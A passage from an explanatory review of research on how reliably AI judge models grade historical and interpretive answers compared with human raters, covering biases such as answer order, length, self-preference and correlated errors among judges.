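| Wrong answers it rejected | 14 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Overall agreement with the historian | 68% | 68% |

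The overall rates are identical, but the judge made nearly opposite errors. When given the documents, it accepted every good answer and more than half of the bad ones. When given the reference answer, it rejected half of the good ones. Other researchers have found the same strictness when a reference is short or incomplete.

In Pellet and colleagues' own table, the judge called 36 answers correct when it had the documents, and the historian had marked 16 of those as wrong. This makes it hard to accept their description of the judge as highly reliable when it calls an answer correct. Some of the 16 may have been partly right, because the comparison counted partly correct answers as wrong. Others may have agreed with the documents without answering the question. A judge that only checks for contradictions would call both kinds correct.

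Requiring both verdicts to be favorable would have been safer, letting through at most 6 of the 30 wrong answers, but it would have kept only 10 of the 20 correct ones. All of these rates are rough because they are based on a single historian and 50 answers. For example, the judge correctly rejected 14 of the 30 wrong answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 64%.

The French documents were also harder to use than encyclopedia entries. Some debates were tens of thousands of words long, and the questions were often about attitudes and contrasts rather than dates. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that models extracted facts less well from long collections in several languages, and that having a model condense the material first reduced the problem.

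### Events with two competing accounts

A source is harder to supply when governments or political movements have promoted a false version of events. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 such events from 45 countries and regions, three quarters of them from 1900 to 1990, with a factual and a revisionist account of each. In the factual account of the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, a Soviet waste tank exploded, spread radiation across the Urals and forced villagers to leave. In the revisionist account, the explosion was a small industrial accident, and reports of radiation were rumors or foreign lies.

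A model wrote 11 requests about each event, including a question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five mid-sized models answered all of them, producing 27,500 answers. One museum label about Kyshtym described a burst dam that killed hundreds of people, which never happened.

Three judge models received each answer with both accounts and labelled whether it matched the factual one. The majority vote set the final label. The judges were instructed not to penalize correct details missing from the factual account, which gave some protection against the excessive strictness seen in the French study.

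Ortu and colleagues checked the AI judges by asking five people to label a sample of 30 answers. The people agreed with one another at 0.560 on AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The judges' majority label matched the human majority label on 86.2% of answers, with an AC1 of 0.724.

The 86.2% agreement probably comes from 29 answers, since 25 out of 29 gives that figure and no whole number out of 30 does. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 95%. An AC1 of 0.724 at 86.2% agreement also implies that the judges and the people called about half of the sample non-factual. When the requests were neutral, the judges' majority called only 11% to 32% of answers non-factual, depending on the model that wrote them. The sample therefore contained a larger share of non-factual answers than a typical set, and the judges might do better or worse on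 a typical set.

Ortu and colleagues conclude that the judges are at least as consistent as the human raters. But the 0.560 measures agreement between individuals, while the 0.724 measures agreement between two majorities, which tend to agree more often. If people also called about half of the answers non-factual, an AC1 of 0.560 means that two of them agreed on about 78% of answers, as would two people who are each right 87% of the time and make independent errors. The majority of five such people would be right about 98% of the time. A sixth person would match that majority on about 86% of answers, and the majority of a second group of five would match it on about 97%. On these assumptions, the three judges together matched the human majority about as well as one more human rater would have.

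The raters were graduate students in language technology, and no professional historians helped write the accounts or check the answers. Both the students and the judges were given the two accounts. The 86.2% therefore measures how similarly they applied a supplied version of history, and a mistake in that version would not have lowered it. The dataset contains at least one apparent error, an entry whose title dates Guinea's Cultural Revolution to 1960 while the factual account beneath it gives 1968.

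### When the judges disagree with each other

The three judges reported very different error rates for the same answers. Ortu and colleagues also ran a second round, in which the requests explicitly pushed for the revisionist account. These are the percentages of answers that each judge called non-factual:

| Model that wrote the answers | Neutral: GPT-5 nano | Neutral: Qwen3-235B | Neutral: Gemma 3 | Pushed: GPT-5 nano | Pushed: Qwen3-235B | Pushed: Gemma 3 |
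|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 16 | 8 | 18 | 77 | 75 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17 | 8 | 28 | 72 | 72 | 90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 | 11 | 26 | 95 | 93 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 27 | 18 | 33 | 96 | 95 | 83 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 29 | 39 | 97 | 96 | 85 |

One judge rates GPT-4.1 mini unreliable on 8% of neutral requests, and another on 28%. Anyone who quotes an error rate from a single judge should therefore name the judge. The ranking of the five models changes much less between judges, and Ortu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the choice of judge affects the rates more than it affects the comparison between models.

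This conclusion doesn't hold for the second round. GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B ranked Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 mini as the most resistant to the pressure, while Gemma 3 ranked those two last. Gemma 3 can't simply be a stricter judge, because it was more lenient than the others toward the remaining three models. It must have applied the instructions differently to at least some kinds of answer, and adjusting for strictness wouldn't correct that. A developer who used only Gemma 3 to choose the model most resistant to propaganda would have chosen Qwen3-32B, which the other two judges faulted on more than 90% of answers.

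Some of the judges' disagreement probably comes from the kind of errors they were grading. With neutral requests, only 0.8% to 4.2% of the faulty answers, depending on the model, presented the revisionist account as true. Most left out or softened the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid. Describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict" is misleading, but a judge has to decide how much softening is too much. The judges agreed reasonably well on whether an answer passed, with an AC1 of 0.656. But when they graded the failures on a four-point scale, they gave the same grade only 59% of the time. Their AC2 score, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.351.

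### Thin records

Models also do worse where historians have written less. In the Chinese examination study, scores fell for the Liao and Jin dynasties, which left fewer texts than the Tang, Song and Ming. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tests models on Polish school-leaving exams, cites an earlier benchmark on which models did worse on history from outside the English-speaking world, including France's. Among the contested events, the judges' majority called 38% of answers about Guinea non-factual, compared with 11% for Germany and 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union. Each of these places contributed at least 50 events, so the difference isn't due to one or two unusual cases. (Iran's rate was higher still, at 53%, but it rests on a single event.)

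HiST-LLM used a different kind of question, so its high scores for early periods don't necessarily conflict with these results. Hauser and colleagues asked whether a society had a certain feature, which a model can often infer from what it knows about similar societies. A model has much less to reason from when asked about a particular decree or campaign in Guinea.

Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions rather than judging answers, and a judge with a good source can avoid some of their mistakes. But good sources are harder to find where records are thin, for people as well as models. Ortu and colleagues drew mostly on English-language and Western scholarship, so their accounts of Guinea may be weaker than their accounts of Germany, which could explain part of the gap between the two countries.

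No study has varied the source, the quality of the record and the type of question separately. The career study used short texts, well-documented officials and questions about dates and titles, while the French study used long debates and questions about tone, so it is unclear how much each difference mattered. If a judge has a reliable chronicle of the fall of Constantinople, the evidence favors trusting it to reject 1451 as the date. There is much less reason to trust it to decide whether an answer plays down the looting that followed.

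## How do AI and human raters compare on historical interpretation?

On questions of historical interpretation, judge models agree with human raters about as well as human raters agree with one another, which is often not very well. No single fact settles most of these questions, so raters can disagree without any of them being wrong.

Experts agree much less about a text's purpose than about its form. For *Beyond Similarity* (2026), two experts in classical Chinese histories labeled 1,930 places where one text borrowed from another. They agreed 87.3% of the time on whether the borrowing was a quotation or a paraphrase (kappa 0.71), but only 58.9% of the time on its function, such as giving background or support (kappa 0.32). They agreed 77.0% of the time on the writer's attitude to the borrowed words, but chance alone would have produced 68.4% agreement, so kappa was only 0.27.

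Experts tend to disagree about the same texts that models disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, subject-matter experts agreed with each other 93% of the time when models gave a text the same label, but only 60% of the time when the models disagreed.

### Sorting decades into phases

Celli and Spathulas (2025), in *Language Models reach higher Agreement than Humans in Historical Interpretation*, asked models and people to decide which phase of a historical cycle a society was in. The phases come from structural-demographic theory, which holds that societies repeatedly pass through the same five phases. First, a crisis breaks up the old order. Growth follows under a new one, and then the population becomes poorer. In the fourth phase, "elite overproduction", too many wealthy people compete for positions of power. Finally, the state runs short of money and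 unrest spreads, leading back to crisis.

The descriptions come from Chronos, a dataset built from the Seshat databank and Wikipedia. It describes each of 366 societies in about 400 characters per decade. Some entries are very thin. The one for Egypt in the 1340s mentions only the Black Death in Alexandria and a series of short-lived sultans. Each label describes one society's condition, so the fall of Constantinople would point toward crisis for the Byzantines and growth for the Ottomans.

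Three models and three students without history training labeled 106 decades from the same instructions. They also tried a simpler scheme with three labels for economic rise and decline. In a further test, raters returned to the five phases and labeled 93 decades, this time with a standard sequence to start from. A different trio of students did each task. These are the Fleiss' kappas:

| Task | Three models | Three students |
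|---|---|---|
| Five labels | 0.330 | 0.091 |
| Three labels | 0.228 | 0.253 |
| Five labels with a standard sequence | 0.274 | 0.258 |

Celli and Spathulas conclude that models can reach a higher consensus than people, with or without the standard sequence. Only the first row strongly supports this. The students were slightly ahead with three labels, and the models' lead with the standard sequence is too small to mean much. The very low 0.091 may also reflect these three students more than people in general.

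Training seems to help people a lot. In *Benchmarking Historical Phase Recognition from Text and Events*, Celli and Rovera describe an earlier test in which three people labeled 93 Chronos decades. Their kappa rose from 0.206 to 0.455 after a training session and the introduction of the standard sequence. The 0.455 is higher than any figure in the table, including the models'.

Even the models' best result, a kappa of 0.330, is low. If raters used all five labels equally often, two models with that kappa would have chosen the same phase for about 46% of decades. Two students would have matched on about 27%, and two people guessing on 20%.

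Some of this disagreement comes from dating the cycle. The standard sequence has two decades each of growth, impoverishment and elite overproduction, then three of state stress and one of crisis. If two historians accept this sequence completely but one starts the cycle a decade later, they will give the same label to only half the decades, for a kappa of about 0.36. If their starting points are two decades apart, they will match on only one decade in ten, which is worse than chance. A kappa near 0.33 could therefore come from raters who interpret the history in almost the same way. Raters could also agree perfectly without reading any of the descriptions, if they start in the same decade and count along the sequence.

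The models and the students tended to break different rules in the five-label task, which prohibited skipping a phase, moving backward or labeling two adjacent decades as crises. The models skipped more phases (seven, versus three for the students), and the students repeated more crises (11, versus three for the models). Each group moved backward twice. Celli and Spathulas attribute human disagreement to personal bias, and model disagreement to skipped information or invented facts. But they found no invented facts in this experiment, and the counts don't show why either group broke the rules.

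In their larger follow-up, Celli and Rovera had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 label 1,422 decades. The two models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.380 but with the existing human labels at only 0.215 and 0.211, so the models' consensus was a poor guide to the human labels. These figures don't show whether the models or the people interpreted the decades better.

The follow-up also shows a danger in averaging interpretive labels. For Egypt in the 1340s, a decade of plague and short-lived sultans, the human label was state stress, while GPT-4 chose growth and Llama chose elite overproduction. The dataset numbers the phases and averages the models' labels, which here gives impoverishment, a phase that neither model chose. A simplified version of the dataset counts impoverishment as part of a society's rise, so it labels the decade "rise".

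### China in the 1960s

All three students labeled China in the 1960s a crisis. Two of the three models chose growth, the label the theory prescribes. Celli and Spathulas conclude that all three students and one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, showed a Eurocentric bias.

Under the theory, if the 1950s were a crisis, the 1960s must be growth, because a crisis can last only one decade. But the 1960s began in famine and ended in the Cultural Revolution. The description that the raters read contains the words "chaos" and "decline", so a student who chose crisis had a good reason in the text.

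The theory's label has some merit. The Chronos guidelines define growth mainly as population growth after a period of upheaval, and China's population grew quickly for most of the decade. A supporter of the theory could argue that dramatic political events distracted the students from a slower trend. If the students also labeled the 1950s a crisis, they broke an explicit rule.

Neither mistake would be evidence of Eurocentrism. To test for it, researchers could change the names in the description so that it seemed to be about a European country, and see whether the students still chose "crisis". They could also compare the students' labels for equally violent decades in Europe and China. Without such a test, the simplest explanation is that the students gave more weight to the description and the two models gave more weight to the sequence.

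The gold label "growth" is correct only as an account of how the theory classifies China in the 1960s. A historian who rejects the theory has no reason to accept the label as a description of what was happening there. This matters if a developer uses such labels for training. If a user asks what life was like in China in the late 1960s, a judge that prefers an answer describing an age of growth could be applying the theory perfectly and still be rewarding a misleading answer.

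### Could someone have written this in 1914?

Another interpretive task is deciding whether a passage fits the period it is supposed to come from. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, selected 250 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, on subjects that people understand differently now. Alsace, for example, was then part of Germany, and writers often blamed a fungus for beriberi, a disease caused by vitamin deficiency. Writing in the voice of the period, models answered questions based on these passages. Three experts each read 120 of the answers and judged whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have produced each one.

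After a round of practice and discussion, the experts agreed 79.4% of the time. They called about two thirds of the answers plausible, so they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which adjusts for this, was 0.554. They found the task hard and often had to look things up. Some decisions concerned attitudes more than facts. For example, even people with doctorates who had studied the period had no clear standard for how ethnocentric an answer had to be to sound like 1914.

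The verdicts were also hard to interpret because the experts had not judged any authentic passages in the same way. They accepted 80% of the answers from a model fine-tuned (given extra training) on period prose, but real prose from 1914 might have scored about the same or much higher.

Underwood and colleagues therefore tried a second test. They showed a new group of experts four answers to each question and asked which one came from a real book of the period. The experts picked the authentic passage 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Because the researchers knew where each passage came from, this test measures accuracy as well as opinion. It also shows that experts are fallible judges of period writing.

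### Building a scale from comparisons

This experience led to *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that relies on comparisons throughout. It contains 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a date and usually a kind of writer, and the answer has to be right for that context. For example, one question is what a radio textbook published in 1924 would give as the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. The correct answer is "insufficient information", because these antennas did not exist until the 1940s.

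For 520 of the easier questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as the judge and makes a single blind comparison between the new answer and an authentic one. It picks the better answer or calls a tie. The new answer passes if it wins or ties.

Underwood and colleagues tested this judge on pairs for which they knew the right verdict. It failed to reject a wrong answer 2.7% of the time, and they estimate that it would reject a valid answer 4.2% of the time. To get the second figure, they gave the judge pairs of authentic answers, which should have tied, and counted how often it picked a winner. They then halved that rate, because about half of such mistakes would favor the answer being tested.

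Both rates are low, but the 2.7% somewhat understates the judge's errors because it leaves out the questions where the judge did worst. Underwood and colleagues moved a question to the harder group when the judge missed wrong answers to it more than a quarter of the time. The test also used only wrong answers that people had already identified as wrong, and a strong model's own mistakes may be harder to notice.

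The other 346 questions include every request to write in the voice of a period, and many answers to these are partly right. Here Claude Sonnet 5 is the judge, and the scoring has four steps:

1. Each question has at least one authentic answer and three to seven distractors, which are flawed alternatives. The judge compares every pair in both orders and has to choose the answer that better fits the context.
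2. The Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, turns these wins and losses into a strength for each answer. The scale applies to that question only.
3. The judge compares the new answer with all of these reference answers, again in both orders, to find its place on the scale.
4. Another formula converts the gap between the new answer and the average authentic answer into a score from 0 to 1. If there is no gap, the score is 0.90.

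One question concerns a US Army engineer writing about coastal forts in 1861. It asks whether rifled guns, which were more accurate, would replace the large smooth-bore guns. The reference answers had these strengths:

| Reference answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| Authentic passage A | 4.33 |
| Authentic passage B | 1.40 |
| Imitation by Claude Opus 5 | 1.34 |
| Imitation by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 |
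| Text from 1873 with British terminology | −2.33 |
| Text from 1864 on siege warfare | −3.12 |

GPT-4o's answer beat the two period texts at the bottom of the ranking and lost to both imitations. Its strength was −1.65, which gave it a score of 0.159. The judge didn't record its reasons, but GPT-4o had written that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", an outcome that an engineer in 1861 could not have been so sure of.

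The strengths, converted back into probabilities, imply that the judge would choose passage B over Claude's imitation only about 51% of the time, so it could barely tell the authentic passage from the imitation. It would choose passage A over passage B about 95% of the time, although both come from the same engineer. Strength must therefore measure something besides authenticity, perhaps how directly a passage answers the question.

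The order of the answers on this scale is more trustworthy than the distances between them, which also depend on choices that Underwood and colleagues made. Authentic answers often beat every distractor, and then the Bradley–Terry formula has no finite solution, because a wider gap always fits the results better. They add a mild assumption that keeps the strengths moderate, so in these cases the size of the gap comes largely from the assumption. They also chose to set the score of an average authentic answer at 0.90. Without that choice, authentic answers would have scored between 0.33 and 0.65.

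### What the judge knew and what people knew

To check the harder scoring against human opinion, Underwood and colleagues paired two models' answers to each of 90 questions. Two people from a group of six chose the better answer in each pair. They agreed with each other 66.7% of the time, and people agreed with the scoring system's ranking 68.9% of the time. Both rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many close pairs.

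If one answer in each pair was better and everyone's errors were independent, these figures would imply that each person was right about 79% of the time and the scoring system about 83% of the time. With only 90 pairs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The assumption that one answer is better is also doubtful when two imitations are about equally good.

For every question, the judge had a rubric listing reasons to reject an answer, based on criteria that people had written. It also saw an authentic answer whenever neither answer in the comparison was authentic. Underwood and colleagues don't say whether the six people received the rubric or an authentic answer. If they had neither, the test compared people's unaided impressions with a model applying experts' written criteria, and the 68.9% is weak evidence of how well the model would judge history by itself.

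The scoring system was also at a disadvantage because it ranked the two answers only by how each did against the reference answers, not by comparing them directly. People who saw both answers side by side could notice differences that it missed.

Based on the human choices, a reader's chance of preferring the higher-scoring model's answer starts at 50% and rises by about 5 percentage points for every 10 points between the two models on the benchmark's 100-point scale for these writing tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and GPT-4o scored 26.0. By this rule, readers would still prefer GPT-4o's answer on more than a quarter of the questions.

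### Rejecting their own answers

A model that writes a poor imitation of the past usually picks an authentic passage over its own. Underwood and colleagues took answers that had scored below 0.5, paired each with an authentic answer, and gave the pairs to the models that had written the low-scoring answers. Reasoning models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

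This result gives some support to the idea that judging is easier than answering. When Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to questions it had failed, without a reference answer, it scored only about 65%. But the two tests aren't quite comparable, because *Chronologic* always paired a human-written answer with a model-written one. A judge could choose correctly by recognizing machine prose, even if it knew nothing about the period.

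An informal experiment suggests that models use both signs of machine writing and knowledge of history to identify where a text came from. Claude Opus 5 read four sentences that mentioned sleeves and had to find the two that didn't come from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It identified one as machine-written because the sentence named no fabric and ended in vague praise. It dated the other to about 1825–1835 from the names of garments, silks and trimmings. Both answers were correct, but only the second depended on knowing the history of clothing. Signs of machine writing will be much less useful for preference labels, where the judge usually compares two answers that both come from models.

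Some differences between periods are too slight for human or AI raters to catch reliably. A medical textbook from 1888 calls the heartbeat the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model wrote "primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. Underwood and colleagues trained two small models to detect such differences, rather than relying on people or general-purpose models. One estimates a passage's date, and the other distinguishes human prose from imitations.

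### Words that are offensive only in context

Museums and archives often want to warn readers about offensive language in old documents. Zhao, Siro and Hollink, in *LLMs as Annotators*, tested whether models could help identify it, using 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers published between 1890 and 1941. Raters decide whether a highlighted word in each excerpt is contentious in that context by today's standards. The researchers based the models' prompts on the guidelines that human raters had followed, so the models and humans had much more similar guidance than in *Chronologic*.

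Experts agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.578, and crowdworkers at 0.510. With the best prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the human raters at 0.53 and Llama 3 at 0.50. By this measure, either model agreed with people about as well as another crowdworker would have.

Both models matched human labels more often when the human raters agreed with each other. On the 1,254 excerpts where all the raters agreed, both models matched 99% of the expert labels. With crowdworkers' labels included, GPT-4o matched 92% and Llama 3 matched 88%. Across all the excerpts, the rates were 84% and 79%, which implies that on the excerpts where raters disagreed, GPT-4o matched the human majority only about 72% of the time and Llama 3 about 66%.

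The models often flagged words without taking enough account of how they were used. They tended to flag *koppensneller* ("headhunter") as the name of a knife and *primitief* ("primitive") as a description of a plantation's state. False alarms outnumbered misses, partly because most excerpts were harmless. With its best prompt, GPT-4o flagged about 14% of the harmless uses and missed about 24% of the contentious ones. An archive that relied on it would therefore need people to look for missed words as well as review the flagged ones.

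Some of the models' apparent misses may be human mistakes. *Marron* can mean an escaped slave or the color brown, and *homo* in some older texts simply means human. People flagged these harmless uses more often than the models did. Zhao and colleagues count these cases as a weakness of the models, though they suggest that people may have been more sensitive to the words' associations or may not have known the older meanings. But if a newspaper used *marron* to mean brown, the model was right to accept the word, and its correct answer lowered the agreement score.

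Zhao and colleagues also asked the models the same questions repeatedly, with settings that allowed the answers to vary. The models nearly always repeated their verdicts, even on excerpts that had split the human raters. Collecting repeated labels from one model is therefore a poor way to find out whether people would disagree.

### Ranking government agencies

Interpretive labels can be more reliable when researchers pool thousands of them into a ranking. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, used this method to study whether US federal agencies with a liberal reputation were more likely to lose staff in the mass layoffs of 2025. Experts surveyed after the layoffs would already know which agencies had lost staff, and this could influence their answers, so Wu used three models released before the layoffs began.

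Wu prompted each model to choose which of two agencies people perceived as more liberal. Each model compared all 7,503 possible pairs of 123 agencies three times. Wu then used the Bradley–Terry formula to score every agency, counting a tie as half a win for each side. *Chronologic* uses the same formula, but here it produces one scale for all the agencies.

Wu compared the scores with a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. The correlation was 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.82 for Phi-4 and 0.80 for Mistral Small 3. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.90 means that the model and the survey put about 86% of pairs in the same order, and a correlation of 0.80 means about 80%. These rates are much better than those for the hard literary comparisons in *Chronologic*, but many of the comparisons here were easy, such as whether the Environmental Protection Agency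 or the Army has the more liberal reputation.

The question also suits a language model unusually well because it is about reputation, which news coverage records in detail. For the same reason, a survey of informed people is a reasonable gold label. However, researchers published scores from the survey in 2018, so the models may have learned some of them in training. The survey was also about a decade older than the models, so some differences could reflect real changes in how people saw the agencies.

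Wu then ranked the agencies by how much people see them as producing or spreading knowledge. The ranking looks sensible, with the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health among the highest, but no expert survey exists to check it against. Wu recommends using models this way only when there is a good theoretical reason to measure the quality, and when experts could have answered a survey before the event but no longer can.

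Historians have even less chance of surveying their subjects, but Wu's safeguard against hindsight requires a model whose training data ends before the event, and no such model exists for 1453. If a historian asks today's models which Italian cities seemed most likely to send ships to Constantinople, the answers will come from models trained on centuries of writing by people who knew which cities did.

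## What do the disagreements reveal?

Disagreements between a judge model and a person often have causes other than the facts. The judge may favor an answer because it comes first, is longer or was written by a model. It may also lack knowledge that a local expert has, or share with other models a view that many people reject. Adding more judge models does little to correct most of these errors, because different models tend to make the same ones. Disagreement between models is still useful because it shows which labels most need checking.

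### Order, length and tone

Judge models often favor whichever answer comes first. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models compared 1,000 pairs of answers, and all nine leaned toward the first answer even though the prompt warned against it.

Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs regardless of order, and picks the first answer in the other 30. If researchers shuffle the order, the judge will be right on about 15 of those 30, for an accuracy of about 85%. If the better answer always came first, the judge would seem to be right every time. Shuffling turns the bias into random errors, which mostly cancel out in training. Researchers can also identify the 30 doubtful labels by running each pair in both orders.

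Neither method helps with length, because changing an answer's position doesn't change how long it is. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) measured how length affected the scores given to answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five models and a group of local clinicians wrote the answers, which six clinicians and five judge models scored from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The judge models' prompt included an instruction not to let length affect their scores.

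Length affected the judge models anyway. Take an answer of average length that has a 50% chance of scoring above some mark. If it were one standard deviation longer, its chance would be 55% with the clinicians or GPT-5, 72% with Claude Opus 4.1 and 77% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer answers may well be more complete, but all the raters scored the same answers, so quality alone can't explain why Gemini rewarded length so much more than the clinicians did. Every judge model except GPT-5 was also too lenient about irrelevant content. Such a judge would give the paragraph about Mehmed's cannon an advantage over the single correct sentence before checking the year.

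Tone is harder to separate from quality. Crowdworkers miss more errors in confident answers, but polished writing is also easier to read, and a rater can reasonably prefer it. Checking whether people share a model's stylistic preference can help show whether it is a bias. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, using corrections of ungrammatical sentences. Some corrections changed only the errors, while others rewrote the sentence more fluently. In 12 comparisons that involved a rewrite and had a human consensus, the judge models preferred the rewrite 8 times and people preferred it 10 times. Twelve cases are too few to show that people like rewrites more than models do, but without the human verdicts, a researcher might have taken the models' preference as evidence of bias.

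### Do judge models prefer their own writing?

A model that picks its own answer in 75% of comparisons may be biased, or its answers may be better 75% of the time. Researchers need an independent measure of quality to find out. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs that each include one of its own answers, and gold labels show that its answer is better in 60 and worse in 40. If it picks its own answer in 55 of the 60 and in 20 of the 40, it has made 5 mistakes against its own answers and 20 in their favor.

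That imbalance suggests self-preference, but it would also appear if the model wrote long answers and rewarded length. Judging the same pairs with a different model helps separate these explanations. If the second judge makes the same 20 mistakes, the cause is probably something in the answers themselves rather than who wrote them.

Factual questions allow an even simpler explanation. A model that has wrongly learned that Constantinople fell in 1451 will give that date in its answer and accept it when judging. Krumdick and colleagues found, as this explanation predicts, that judges without a human-written reference were especially lenient toward their own answers. A correct reference would help here, but it wouldn't remove a preference for a familiar style.

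*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. This is stronger evidence of self-preference than a high win rate would be, because the human work was better. But in *Chronologic*, reasoning models usually chose an authentic historical passage over their own poor imitation of one.

A much smaller study shows how hard the evidence can be to interpret. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes feedback on practice essays for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools. OpenAI's o4-mini compared this feedback with commentaries from the exam's publisher. Two of the researchers labeled 12 of the same pairs on five criteria, and a third settled their disagreements. The two researchers agreed at an average kappa of 0.578, but o4-mini agreed with the final human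 labels at only 0.139. Jordan and colleagues conclude that models are biased toward feedback written by models.

The judge came from OpenAI and the feedback from Google's Gemma, so this would be a preference for machine writing in general, not for the judge's own. The low kappa is also weaker evidence than it looks, because kappa is zero when one rater gives every item the same label, even if the two raters mostly agree. On two criteria, how actionable the feedback was and how helpful it was overall, o4-mini chose the system's feedback for every essay in the full set, and kappa was exactly zero. The system's feedback may really have been more helpful, since the publisher wrote its commentaries to explain a score.

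Human raters can also favor answers from their own group. In the Rwandan study, answers written by clinicians had 2.65 times the odds of a higher score from the clinician raters. The equivalent figure for models rating answers from their own family was 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5. Williams and colleagues call all three preferences biases. But Rwandan clinicians may write answers that suit Rwandan health workers better, and a panel of Rwandan clinicians would be well placed to notice this.

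### Knowledge that the judge lacks

In Rwanda, the best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of the 11 criteria. To count as a match, a judge's expected score had to fall within 0.2 points of the clinicians' with 95% probability. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. Williams and colleagues also combined the judges, using the weights that best fitted the human scores, but this produced only five matches.

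They attribute much of the gap to what the clinicians knew about local medicine and culture. The clearest example is the demographic bias criterion, which covers unfair assumptions about age, sex, ethnicity or income. The judge models gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians found problems in some. MedGemma's scores were also 0.24 points further from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, and GPT-5's were 0.12 points further, but a smaller OpenAI model's were closer.

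Local knowledge doesn't explain all the disagreements, though. The models did not fail in the same way on the criterion that measures it most directly, whether an answer understood the local context. Some mismatches may reflect how strictly each model scores on a five-point scale. Williams and colleagues also point out that they had no gold label. The human scores came from clinicians who discussed their differences until they were within a point of each other, so a model that disagreed with them could sometimes have been right.

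More specific instructions may help, because a judge needs less local knowledge when someone who has it has written it into the criteria. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's HealthBench, which gives the judge yes-or-no criteria written for each case, such as whether the answer states the right dose. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria it evaluated.

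### Views that models share

Models also agree with one another on matters of taste, where no answer is correct. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) examined which sentences people and models select as important. It used 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes in 120 web documents. Eighteen models ranked the sentences in the same documents, and the study compared each model's top fifth with an equal number of sentences from each reader.

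In a typical document of 70 sentences, two human readers shared about 4 of their 14 choices. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, shared nearly 9. Some of this overlap comes from the sentences' position and length. After subtracting that part, the readers shared 0.6 sentences and the two models 2.8. These two models agreed unusually often, but the median pair of models still shared about 1.3, more than twice the human figure.

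Larger and newer models agreed more with each other and with readers, but no model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed among themselves. Part of the gap between people and models comes from the study's design. Every model had the same instructions, while one reader might highlight a sentence to quote it and another to remember it. The study also used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Treating both the same way halved the gap between the two leading models and the readers.

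Shared views matter more when people use a label to make a decision. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to questions in the style of Thailand's bar exam. All of them had the official grading rules and a reference answer. The alpha for agreement was 0.77 among three leading models but only 0.36 among the examiners.

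On the ten answers to two of the questions, both groups reached 0.75. The difference came entirely from the third question, where some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The grading rules don't cover this. Two examiners treated the reasoning as good and gave 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third treated it as nearly worthless and gave 1 or 2. On the most disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models gave scores in or near the two generous examiners' range, and three gave scores between that range and the strict examiner's. The remaining model, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave an average of 2.33 but did not consistently score as low as the strict examiner.

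If a third of Thai examiners took the strict view, a panel of 26 would usually include eight or nine who did. The study can't show how common that view is, because only one examiner took it and only a few answers were in dispute. But it does show that agreement among models can hide a dispute among examiners. A developer who saw only the 0.77 might conclude that the rules were clear, when they left a point open that two competent examiners could decide in opposite ways. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that choosing the judge that best matches a human panel makes this worse, since any model that took the minority view would score lower and not be chosen.

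### Why nine judges can count as two

If three judges are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right only 85% of the time, and two of the judges add nothing. Real panels fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe this with an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

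Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 when one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 when all the judges are wrong on exactly the same items.

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority answer from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. By a similar calculation, ten people were equivalent to about six independent people.

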